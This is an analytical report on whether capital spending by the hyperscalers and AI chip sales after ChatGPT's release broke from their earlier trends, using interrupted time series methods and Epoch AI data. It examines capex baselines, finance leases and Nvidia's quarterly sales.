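# The AI investment wave after ChatGPT: did frontier training compute break from its trend?

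## What is the experiment, and what would count as a break from trend?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) offered it free during a "research preview" and asked users for feedback. The underlying language model came from the company's GPT-3.5 series and had finished training early that year, so the launch did not involve a new giant training run. Around ChatGPT's third anniversary, OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users. Meanwhile, the largest technology companies multiplied their data-centre budgets. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

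How these budgets responded to ChatGPT can help show whether a sudden rush of money could push the computation used to train the largest AI models far above its earlier trend. Developers have improved their models in large part by training them with more computation. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles statistics on AI, attributes most of the growth in that computation since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware. Spending can also rise more suddenly than hardware improves, because a company can double its budget in one board meeting.

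Forecasters of AI progress care about breaks from trend because a jump in computation could bring a jump in what AI can do. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for the foundation Open Philanthropy simulates how fast the largest training run grows, taking rising investment into account. Its median prediction is that AI will take three years to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, and faster spending would shorten that time. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) says that a large jump may be necessary for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Its researchers had seen no argument that convinced them such a jump was more likely than the very low base rate for all technologies. ChatGPT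 is a real case of a striking AI result followed by a rush of investment, with known dates and figures.

### The quantities

Capital expenditure (capex) is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Some companies include equipment they obtain through finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, and others leave it out. To count capex consistently, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses company filings and adds new finance leases to cash spending for Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. Even when counted consistently, capex is only a rough measure of spending on chips. Fitzgerald reports that about 35% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to data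 centres and the rest to servers and networking equipment.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments and all later use of the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-4 (March 2023) 2 × 10²⁵ and Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023) 5 × 10²⁵. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. A frontier model is one of the largest by training compute when it is released. Epoch AI has used both the top ten and the top five as the cut-off.

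Running a trained model to serve users or do tasks is called inference. It needs much the same chips as training, so a chip purchase alone is weak evidence of which use the buyer planned.

Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The measure uses chips' specifications, and real performance can fall well short of them.

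Training compute equals the number of chips × peak speed per chip × the share of that peak actually reached × time. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Twenty thousand H100s running at a quarter of that speed for 100 days perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Gemini Ultra's training used.

### Growth rates

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Writers on the subject express the same fact as a doubling time or as powers of ten per year, which they often call orders of magnitude (OOM). If *g* is the yearly growth factor, then:

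doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln *g*

powers of ten per year = log₁₀ *g*

For *g* = 5, the doubling time is 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Compute grows by 0.70 powers of ten per year, so a tenfold increase takes 1 / 0.70 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. We can also calculate *g* from two models. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3 and came out 2.8 years later. Since 67 to the power 1/2.8 is 4.5, frontier training compute grew about 4.5× per year between these two models.

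Training compute equals the money spent on a run times the computation each dollar buys, so the growth factors of the two multiply. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5× per year and that chip price-performance, the computing speed a dollar of chips buys, rises 1.49× per year. Their product is 5.2×, close to the observed 5× yearly growth in training compute. In powers of ten, the two rates are 0.54 and 0.17, which add, so spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth. This share is approximate because the two estimates may not cover the same years. The table converts Epoch AI's recent growth rates for the relevant series.

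| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time | Powers of ten per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Cost of training runs | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Hyperscaler capex | 1.7× | 16 months | 0.23 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× | 21 months | 0.17 |

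Epoch AI's 90% interval around the 5× yearly growth figure runs from 4× to 6×. Over three years, 4× growth multiplies compute by 64, 5× by 125 and 6× by 216. A model trained with 70% more compute than the central projection after three years would therefore still be consistent with the old trend.

### From a result to a larger model

Investment goes through several steps before it reaches a training run. Executives see a result such as ChatGPT and decide to spend. They order chips and start building data centres. A developer then trains a model on the finished machines and releases it some months later. A separate data series tracks each step: capex in the quarterly accounts, chip deliveries, data-centre computing capacity, and the training compute of models by release date.

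Each link also has its own lag. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital estimated that developers who used to train a model in 6 to 12 months now had to add 18 to 24 months of construction before they could start. That fits the satellite and permit records in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, in which the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The records add another timing gap, because Epoch AI tries to count chips when they are delivered and ready to install, which can be some time before they are switched on. Spending can also come years after a decision. Fitzgerald notes that Meta has committed to data centres in Louisiana and Texas on which its lease payments begin only in 2029 and 2028, respectively.

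Chip purchases and the compute used in the largest training runs are connected, but only loosely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) credits the growth of training compute mainly to larger AI supercomputers, the biggest of which held more than 100,000 chips by then. But Epoch AI estimated the shares of the five best-equipped developers and found that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. So chip purchases could rise sharply while the largest training runs stayed on trend. Training compute can also grow faster than the world's stock of chips if runs last longer or use a larger share of it, though Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that the share cannot rise forever.

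### What a natural experiment needs

We cannot compare AI budgets after ChatGPT's release with budgets in a world where it was never released. Public health researchers often face the same problem, so they look for natural experiments. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines these as events outside a researcher's control that divide a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure. For example, Scotland set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018 and England did not, so researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths in the two countries.

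When everyone is exposed to an event, the usual substitute for a control group is an interrupted time series. This method needs an event with a clear date, enough earlier measurements to establish the trend before it, and an estimate of what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) applies the method to Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Hospital admissions for acute coronary events after that date were about 11% below the level projected from the earlier trend.

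ChatGPT's release has a clear date, but there is no unaffected group to compare against, because every large technology company learned of it in the same weeks. The companies can only be compared with their own past, and that comparison cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of other events around the same time. GPT-4 followed within four months, and Nvidia's H100 was just reaching customers.

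*Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* (de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2021) calls for an event that the outcome under study did not cause, and warns that people may react before the official date. ChatGPT does poorly on both counts. OpenAI trained it on supercomputers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so it was partly a product of the spending whose later course it is supposed to explain. At least one company, Microsoft, was also building for large models before ChatGPT's release.

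There is also less data than in the Italian case. Lopez Bernal and colleagues had 59 monthly totals, each of several hundred admissions or more. Companies report capex only four times a year, and only a handful of models a year reach the frontier. The ChatGPT episode is a natural experiment in the loose sense, but a weak one by the standards of researchers who work with natural experiments.

### A jump, faster growth, or the old path

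In an invented example, training compute starts at 1 unit and grows 5× a year, and a striking result appears just after the year 2 measurement.

| Year | Old path continues | One-off jump in level | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 | 500 | 200 |
| 4 | 625 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 12,500 | 12,800 |

In the jump column, a burst of extra spending multiplies the level by four once, and growth then returns to 5× a year. In the last column, the yearly growth factor rises from 5 to 8 and stays there. By year 5 the two columns are almost equal, at about four times the old path. An observer who saw only the year 5 figure could not tell which had happened, but the difference matters for later years. By year 8 the faster-growing series would be more than four times as large as the other.

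The regression formula in *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* covers all three cases. Applied to the logarithm of training compute *C*, it reads:

log₁₀ *C* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*X* + β₃(*t* − *t\**)*X*

Here *t\** is the date of the event, and *X* is 0 before it and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the old growth rate in powers of ten per year, which is 0.70 in the invented series. β₂ is the jump, which is 0.60 for a fourfold increase. β₃ is the change in growth rate, which is 0.20 for a move from 5× to 8× per year. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the old path has continued. Setting *X* to zero throughout gives the counterfactual.

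AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress it represents at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years of progress, of which five have passed, so the jump is 95 years. By this measure the fourfold jump in the table is tiny, worth only about ten months of growth at the old rate of 5× a year. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more substantial, and its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found ten events in the history of technology with a clear jump of more than a century. For training compute, a ten-year jump would mean an increase of 5¹⁰, or almost ten-million-fold, which no budget could buy. That threshold is too high for a series that grows this fast, and a jump of even one or two years (5×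 or 25×) would be a very large event.

Two of AI Impacts' working rules apply here. First, progress that stalls and then catches up with the old trend line does not count as a jump, so a very large model that follows a long gap between record models may not be a break. Second, its researchers generally accept a new, faster growth rate only from the third data point, because one surprising model could be a fluke.

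Lopez Bernal and colleagues add that one should choose the expected pattern before looking at the outcome, since choosing the best-fitting shape afterwards will sometimes mean fitting noise. The chain from result to model suggests that capex could bend within a few quarters and that training compute should bend later. On Sequoia Capital's figures, a company that decided to build the day after ChatGPT's release would have finished training on the new site between late 2024 and late 2025, though putting new chips in existing buildings could shorten the wait. The faster growth might also be temporary, in which case the series would return to 5× growth after a few years but stay permanently above its old trend line.

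An unchanged trend would be the hardest outcome to interpret. The investment may have made no difference to the largest training runs, or it may have sustained growth that was about to slow for lack of chips or willing investors. The regression cannot distinguish these cases because its counterfactual assumes that the old trend would have continued without the investment.

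## How far did capital spending rise above its earlier path?

Capex is the first step from result to model. The investment manager Vanguard has charted total yearly capex for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle back to 2020 (Baynes, 2026). The 2026 figure comes from analysts' forecasts that Bloomberg had collected by 31 July. The last two columns of the table carry forward the 2020–22 growth rate.

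| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Change on previous year | Old path at 28% a year ($ billion) | Capex against old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | | | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% | | |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% | | |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | 204 | −24% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% | 261 | −8% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% | 334 | +25% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 777 | +87% | 427 | +82% |

### Checking the series

Vanguard's figures for the five companies' capex from 2021 to 2025 add up to $1,101 billion. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) also puts the same companies' capex at $1.1 trillion over the past five years.

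Vanguard does not say whether its 2025 capex total of $416 billion includes finance leases, but it must leave out most of them. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, from the site where Fitzgerald publishes his capex counts, gives the same total for only four companies, with their finance leases included. Vanguard's total also covers Oracle, which raised its annual capex plan to $50 billion that December, according to CIO Dive. If Vanguard had counted leases too, nothing would be left for Oracle's spending, so the match between the two totals is a coincidence.

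The dip in 2023 was largely due to Amazon. According to the companies' own accounts, Amazon cut its purchases of property and equipment from $63.6 billion in 2022 to $52.7 billion in 2023, a fall of almost $11 billion. The five-company total fell by only $5 billion, so the other four together spent about $6 billion more than the year before.

### The old path

The companies' capital spending rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022, a yearly growth factor of √(159/97) = 1.28. Had that growth continued, they would have spent $204 billion in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. They spent about a quarter less than that. Spending was still slightly below the earlier path in 2024 and passed it only in 2025.

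From 2023 to 2025 the five companies spent $811 billion in total, compared with the $798 billion they would have spent on the earlier path. By the end of 2025, the boom had only slightly more than offset the preceding slump, so nearly all of the excess in the running total dates from 2026.

By AI Impacts' measure, the 2026 forecast is about 2.4 years ahead of the earlier path. That is far below the ten-year threshold but a large lead for an annual budget.

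Growth in capital spending has risen each year, from 56% to 73% to 87%, though the last figure is partly a forecast. This looks like faster growth rather than a one-off jump, and it gives the three data points that AI Impacts asks for.

The change in growth depends on the starting year. Capex grows by 72% a year from 2023 to 2026, but some of that is a rebound from a low 2023. From 2022 to 2026, the dip and the rebound cancel out, and growth is 49% a year. In an interrupted time series regression, the old slope is 0.11 orders of magnitude per year, and the change in slope (β₃) is about 0.13 measured from 2023 and 0.06 measured from 2022.

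### Other baselines

One unusual year can distort a growth rate calculated from only three yearly totals, and these three include the pandemic. Amazon's capital spending rose from $40.1 billion in 2020 to $61.1 billion in 2021, accounting for $21 billion of the five companies' $34 billion increase. Amazon runs a retail business with warehouses and delivery vans as well as the cloud service AWS, so much of this spending may have been unrelated to computing.

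Leaving Amazon out hardly changes the baseline. The other four companies' spending grew by just under 30% a year from 2020 to 2022. By 2025, their spending was about 36% above its earlier path, compared with 25% for all five companies.

Leases affect the growth rate more. Amazon acquired $11.6 billion of equipment through finance leases in 2020 but only $0.7 billion in 2022, because it moved from leasing to buying. Adding these leases to capital spending lowers the five-company growth rate for 2020–22 from 28% to 21% a year. Including other companies' leases, especially Microsoft's, would change the rate again.

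There is less evidence for the years before the pandemic. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, which is growth of 32% a year. Voronoi is a weaker source than a company filing, but its 2020 figure is consistent with Vanguard's $97 billion for the same four companies plus Oracle.

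The next table shows how far Vanguard's figures are above or below the earlier path on four baselines. The first three baselines start from the 2022 total, and the last starts from the 2023 total.

| Baseline years | Growth per year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–20 | 32% | −26% | −13% | +15% | +63% |
| 2020–22 | 28% | −24% | −8% | +25% | +82% |
| 2021–22 | 21% | −20% | +3% | +46% | +125% |
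| 2020–23 | 17% | in baseline | +34% | +98% | +218% |

The last row gives by far the largest break. Even if most 2023 budgets owed little to ChatGPT, 2023 is not a clean "before" year, because Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had already raised its capex by 45% that year, according to Platformonomics. The baseline also ends in a dip, which makes any recovery look like a break.

Capital spending in 2025 may not have broken from its earlier trend, despite the size of the sums. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites Bloomberg figures showing that spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rose from $31 billion a decade ago to $359 billion in 2025. If the earlier figure is for 2016, which fits Voronoi's data better than 2015 does, spending grew by 31% a year over nine years. That is about the same as the pre-pandemic rate, even though that period includes most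 of the AI boom. Extending the late-2010s trend would have given a figure fairly close to the 2025 total.

The same person would have badly underestimated spending in 2026, which is forecast to be at least 60% above the old path on every baseline in the table.

The other large American companies in the S&P 500 share index also provide a comparison. The five hyperscalers accounted for 13% of the index's capex in 2020 and 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global. Combined with Vanguard's totals, these shares imply that the rest of the index raised its capex by about half in five years, while the five companies' capex more than quadrupled. A general investment boom therefore cannot explain most of the rise. The comparison is rough because the rest of the index includes chipmakers and power companies that AI spending also affects.

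### Epoch AI's quarterly measure

Annual totals are too coarse to date a change in growth, and the companies' capex figures are not comparable. As Epoch AI explains, Microsoft's headline figure includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta adds the principal it repays on leases to its purchases, while Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases. For example, Meta (2026) reported capital expenditures of $72.2 billion for 2025, which included $69.7 billion of purchases and $2.5 billion of lease repayments.

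Epoch AI extracts each quarter's cash purchases and new finance leases from the standard machine-readable tags in American companies' filings, rather than using these headline figures. Where a company reports only a running total for the year, Epoch AI subtracts the earlier quarters. It has to infer Meta's and Oracle's new leases from changes in their lease assets, so its figures for those leases may be too low.

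Epoch AI then fits a constant growth rate to the logarithm of the five-company total from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's release, to the end of 2025. It finds growth of 72% a year (90% interval 66% to 78%), rounded to 70% in its summary. It puts the 2025 total at nearly $500 billion and extrapolates to $770 billion for 2026. Fitting cash purchases alone also gives growth of about 70% a year, so including leases raises the level of spending but has little effect on its growth since 2023.

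That narrow interval shows how steady growth has been since GPT-4. It does not measure a change from earlier years, because Epoch AI's data begin only in 2022 and the fit starts close to the low point. The choice of starting year has a large effect on the growth rate. Vanguard's figures grow by 64% a year from 2023 to 2025, but by only 38% a year from 2022 to 2025. The difference between 70% and the earlier 28% therefore includes the rebound from the low point as well as any break from the trend.

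Spending has since stayed close to the extrapolation. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported actual spending of $156.1 billion, up from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The same trend implies more than $1 trillion in 2027.

### Spending in 2026

Growth has sped up during 2026. Fitzgerald counted $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second and 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024. Amazon's capital spending rose 118% from a year earlier and Google's rose 114%.

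The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. By late October, their combined guidance (the forecasts they give investors) was $720–740 billion for the full year. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports the same range. That leaves roughly $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. If Oracle spends around $50 billion, the five-company total will be $770–790 billion, close to both Vanguard's figure and Epoch AI's extrapolation.

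The companies raised their guidance for most of the year. Fitzgerald's totals were at least $640 billion in January, $695–725 billion in April and $720–745 billion in July. The small reduction in October came from Microsoft, which lowered its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers of data-centre capacity delivered late.

Outside analysts' average forecast for 2026 AI capex rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to Reuters figures that The Next Web (2026) cites. In January, analysts therefore expected spending only about 14% above the 28% growth path, and did not foresee the break that now looks clear in the 2026 figures.

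Some of the extra money is going to higher component prices. Fitzgerald noted that the main complaint on the companies' April conference calls had shifted from a shortage of capacity to the soaring cost of components. A dollar of capital spending in 2026 may therefore add less computing power than the long-run improvement in chip price-performance would suggest.

### What capex leaves out and lets in

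Many of the differences between published totals come from how they treat finance leases. Microsoft obtained $29 billion of equipment through these leases in 2025, about a quarter of its capex in Platformonomics' count. That could account for half of the $57 billion gap between Platformonomics' and Bloomberg's totals for the big four that year.

Accounting rules can also move a lease in or out of capex even if the building doesn't change. BTW Media reports that Microsoft assumes its data centres last 25 years instead of 15, starting with its 2027 fiscal year, which began in July 2026. Accountants generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease that used to meet this test may now fail it, and would then be left out of any measure that counts only finance leases.

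Other arrangements never count as capex. Meta owns 20% of the $27 billion company that is building its Hyperion data centres in Louisiana, and it will record its payments for using them as operating costs. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had committed to $58.5 billion of future payments on leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centres. It also owed suppliers $15.1 billion for property and equipment, up from $10.3 billion a year earlier, so it received almost $5 billion more of these assets in 2025 than it paid for. Capex therefore underestimates the build-out, probably by a growing amount.

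Amazon's total capex, by contrast, overstates its data-centre spending because it includes warehouses. In 2025 AWS accounted for $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion total, and the other $38 billion or so went mostly to retail and satellites. AWS's share was 72% in 2025 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, against a ten-year average that Fitzgerald puts at 44%. Because the share has risen well above that average, Amazon's total understates how fast its data-centre spending has grown.

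The companies' annual totals also cover different months, because Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May. When spending grows by 70% a year, a twelve-month total that ends six months earlier is about 23% smaller. This may be one reason FactSet (2026) expected the five companies to spend just over $690 billion in fiscal 2026, well below forecasts for the calendar year. Epoch AI matches each fiscal quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most, which removes most of the problem.

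The five companies are also only part of the AI industry. They owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that a common forecast of $794 billion for hyperscaler capex in 2026 understates worldwide AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates AI investment in the United States by about the same amount.

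### How much of the spending is for AI?

None of the five companies discloses what share of its capex goes to AI. Epoch AI approached the question for Microsoft by looking at the company's gross property and equipment, which is the total original purchase price of the property and equipment it owns. This total rises when Microsoft acquires an asset and falls when it retires one, so its growth mainly reflects expansion. Replacing an old server with a new one at the same price, for example, leaves the total unchanged.

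The total grew by $68 billion in the second half of 2025. Servers, network equipment and other computer hardware made up 57% of the growth, and buildings made up 39%.

Epoch AI's figures allow us to reconstruct the whole calculation. Capex was about $65 billion on its standard measure. Microsoft also received about $16 billion more equipment than it paid for, and it retired roughly $13 billion of old assets:

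growth in gross assets = capex + rise in unpaid bills − retirements

68 ≈ 65 + 16 − 13

Microsoft therefore acquired about $81 billion of assets, of which about $68 billion, or 84%, was for expansion. If the rest replaced ordinary cloud servers, 84% is a rough upper limit on the AI share.

Correcting for retirements also raises the hardware share, because most retired assets are servers, which wear out faster than buildings. If all $13 billion of retired assets were computer hardware, hardware would have made up about 64% of what Microsoft acquired, instead of 57%. This is consistent with Microsoft's description of a later quarter, April to June 2026, in which about two-thirds of its $41 billion of capex went on short-lived assets, primarily processors.

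The accounts don't show how much of the expansion was for AI. Microsoft's ordinary cloud business was also growing, and a new data centre can hold both AI servers and ordinary cloud servers. Epoch AI relies on Microsoft's statements to investors for its claim that AI is a substantial driver of the expansion.

Those statements suggest that AI's share of spending has risen since 2022. If so, AI spending rose above its earlier path sooner and more sharply than total capex did. Although total capex was flat in 2023, the companies could have shifted a large part of their budgets to AI that year, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records a surge in AI chip sales in the same year.

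## Did the supply of AI computing power jump?

The supply of AI computing power jumped in 2023, the same year total capex dipped. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× that year, led by Nvidia's new H100. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimate growth since 2024 at about 2.5× a year.

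Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since then, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

Shipments of Google's chips had no such lull. Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026) that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. The third-quarter total of two million H100e is more than four times what Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2023.

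### How Epoch AI counts chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not how many chips of each type it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's "compute" revenue, which covers chips and servers but not most networking equipment. It assumes that 95–99% of this is hardware, uses the company's comments to investors to divide the money among chip models, and then divides by an estimated price:

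chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of revenue ÷ price per chip

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters. To convert Nvidia's sales to calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes that sales are steady within each fiscal quarter, which slightly blurs any sudden rise.

Sales totals from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's estimates. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and the later H200) outside China, while Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million. For the next generation, Blackwell, Huang gave a figure of 3 million, and Epoch AI estimates about 2.5 million.

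According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion*, the research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold 500,000 H100s in a single quarter of 2023. That is higher than Epoch AI's estimates of about 260,000 for the third calendar quarter and 422,000 for the fourth. Omdia's number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because 500,000 H100s at $29,000 each would account for all $14.5 billion of the quarter's data-centre revenue, leaving nothing for networking or other chips.

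### Nvidia's sales, quarter by quarter

Epoch AI publishes estimates of sales by chip model. In the fourth quarter of 2022, for example, Nvidia sold about 113,000 A100s, its previous flagship chip. Each counts as 0.32 H100e, so they total 35,700 H100e. Adding 32,500 H100s and 8,900 H100e of A800s, a version of the A100 for China, gives about 77,000 H100e. The next table shows the same calculation for other quarters, using the estimates of 28 January 2026. The low and high ends of each range are the sums of the 5th and 95th percentiles for each model. The last column includes the versions of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

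| Quarter | Nvidia sales (thousand H100e) | Range | Share from the H100 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71 | 55–93 | 0% |
| Q3 2022 | 74 | 57–95 | 8% |
| Q4 2022 | 77 | 62–96 | 42% |
| Q1 2023 | 92 | 75–112 | 70% |
| Q2 2023 | 212 | 176–256 | 87% |
| Q3 2023 | 343 | 285–412 | 92% |
| Q4 2023 | 450 | 378–535 | 98% |
| Q4 2024 | 1,238 | 1,052–1,454 | 59% |
| Q3 2025 | 2,373 | 2,022–2,791 | 5% |

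The 2023 figures appear to have changed little in later revisions, since a newer Epoch AI dataset on chip spending implies almost exactly the same H100 sales for that year.

Nvidia's quarterly sales of computing power grew 5.8× between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023. If the errors in the two quarters are independent, the range is roughly 4.4× to 7.7×. An error that affects both quarters, such as assuming too high a price for the H100, would partly cancel out. Including Google's TPUs gives combined growth of 5.5× to 5.9×, depending on how one fills in a missing month of Google data.

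Nvidia's sales then grew 2.7× or 2.8× in 2024 and 2.9× in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Because Nvidia's own sales growth slowed after 2023, the slowdown cannot be a side effect of Epoch AI adding more chipmakers to its count.

### Why older growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published two other growth rates, 3.3× a year since 2022 and 2.3× a year since 2019, which seem to conflict with the 6× and 2.5×.

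Epoch AI presents the 3.3× annual rate (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×) as growth in total computing capacity, but it fitted the trend to the quantity of computing power sold each quarter. The rate averages over a flat 2022, the surge of 2023 and the slower growth that followed. Calculating growth from the endpoints alone gives nearly the same rate, 3.4× a year, because recorded sales in the third quarter of 2025 were about 55 times those in the second quarter of 2022.

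Some of that growth comes from wider coverage. Epoch AI counts AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024. It expects this to have little effect because, it says, they made less than 10% of AI chips at the start of that year. In its January table, however, they supply about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Amazon accounts for more than half of that share, and its figures are the ones Epoch AI trusts least. Nvidia's sales alone grew 2.9× a year over the same period.

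The 2.3× rate (2.2× to 2.5×) is about Nvidia's installed base, meaning all the company's data-centre chips in working order at a given date. Epoch AI measured it in 16-bit operations, subtracted chips that had probably failed, and ended the series in 2024. A stock moves more slowly than sales because it also contains the chips of earlier years:

yearly growth factor of the stock = 1 + (net additions during the year ÷ stock at the start)

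A surge in sales also soon becomes hard to see in a fast-growing stock. By early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e. Nvidia's 2023 sales came to 1.1 million H100e, about 7% of that total.

An installed base changes slowly, but that only partly explains why the surge is missing from the installed-base series. In that series, the stock of Nvidia computing power grows about 1.7× in 2023 and 2.7× in 2024, so it accelerates a year later than the sales estimates do. The stock gains roughly 520,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2022 and 570,000 in 2023, while the sales estimates for those years are 270,000 and 1.1 million.

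Two assumptions in the older work probably account for most of this gap. Epoch AI assumed that chip prices fall by 30% a year, which would have halved the A100's price by 2022. It therefore counted more chips per dollar of Nvidia's 2022 revenue than the newer estimates, which use a price of $10,000–15,000. The older work also inferred the mix of chips from the opening dates of known data centres, so it counted H100s only once a data centre was running. The sales series is the better guide to 2023 because it draws on what Nvidia said it was shipping at the time.

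### A jump in level, then the old growth rate

Sales growth of 6× for one year followed by 2.5× looks more like a one-off jump in level than a lasting change in the growth rate. Whether it was depends on how fast sales were growing before ChatGPT. The evidence on that is thin because only the installed-base series goes back far enough. Its yearly additions grew about 2.4× in 2021 and 2.7× in 2022, close to the rate since 2024. If these figures are right, the surge raised the level of sales, which have since grown at about the old rate.

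Sales grew 6× in 2023 and ended the year 2.4 times as high as they would have been with 2.5× growth. By AI Impacts' measure, that gap equals about 11 or 12 months of progress at the earlier rate.

Even this may overstate the jump, because Nvidia's sales barely grew during 2022 and some of the 2023 growth may have just made up for that stall. Buyers who knew the H100 was coming had a reason to wait for it, much as buyers in 2026 may be waiting for Rubin. Extending the second-quarter 2022 figure at 2.5× a year gives 282,000 H100e for the fourth quarter of 2023. Nvidia sold 1.6 times that, putting it only about six months ahead of the trend.

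The installed-base series probably overstates additions in 2022, for the reasons above. If so, growth before ChatGPT was slower than 2.5× a year, the jump was larger, and growth since 2024 has been faster than the old rate. The three quarters of flat sales in 2022 are too few to define a trend, though if they did, almost the entire 5.8× would count as a break.

### More money or better chips?

Computing power sold equals money spent times computing power per dollar. At the prices in Epoch AI's table, buyers spent about $2.5 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in the fourth quarter of 2022 and $11.4 billion a year later, 4.6 times as much. The rest of the increase came from better hardware:

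5.8 ≈ 4.6 × 1.3

In powers of ten, spending supplied 0.66 of the 0.77, or 86%.

The hardware factor comes from the switch from the A100, which cost about $12,000, to the H100, which cost about $25,000. The H100 had 3.2 times the speed for 2.1 times the price, so it provided 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar. Average computing power per dollar rose by less because H100s already made up a third of Nvidia chip spending at the end of 2022.

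These figures assume an H100 price of $25,000, which matches Huang's remark that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from its 4 million Hopper chips. But both of his numbers look rounded, and Epoch AI estimates a price nearer $30,000 for 2023, when H100s were reportedly scarce. If the H100 price was $30,000 in both quarters, spending rose 5.1× and hardware improved only 1.15×, which raises the share due to spending to 92%.

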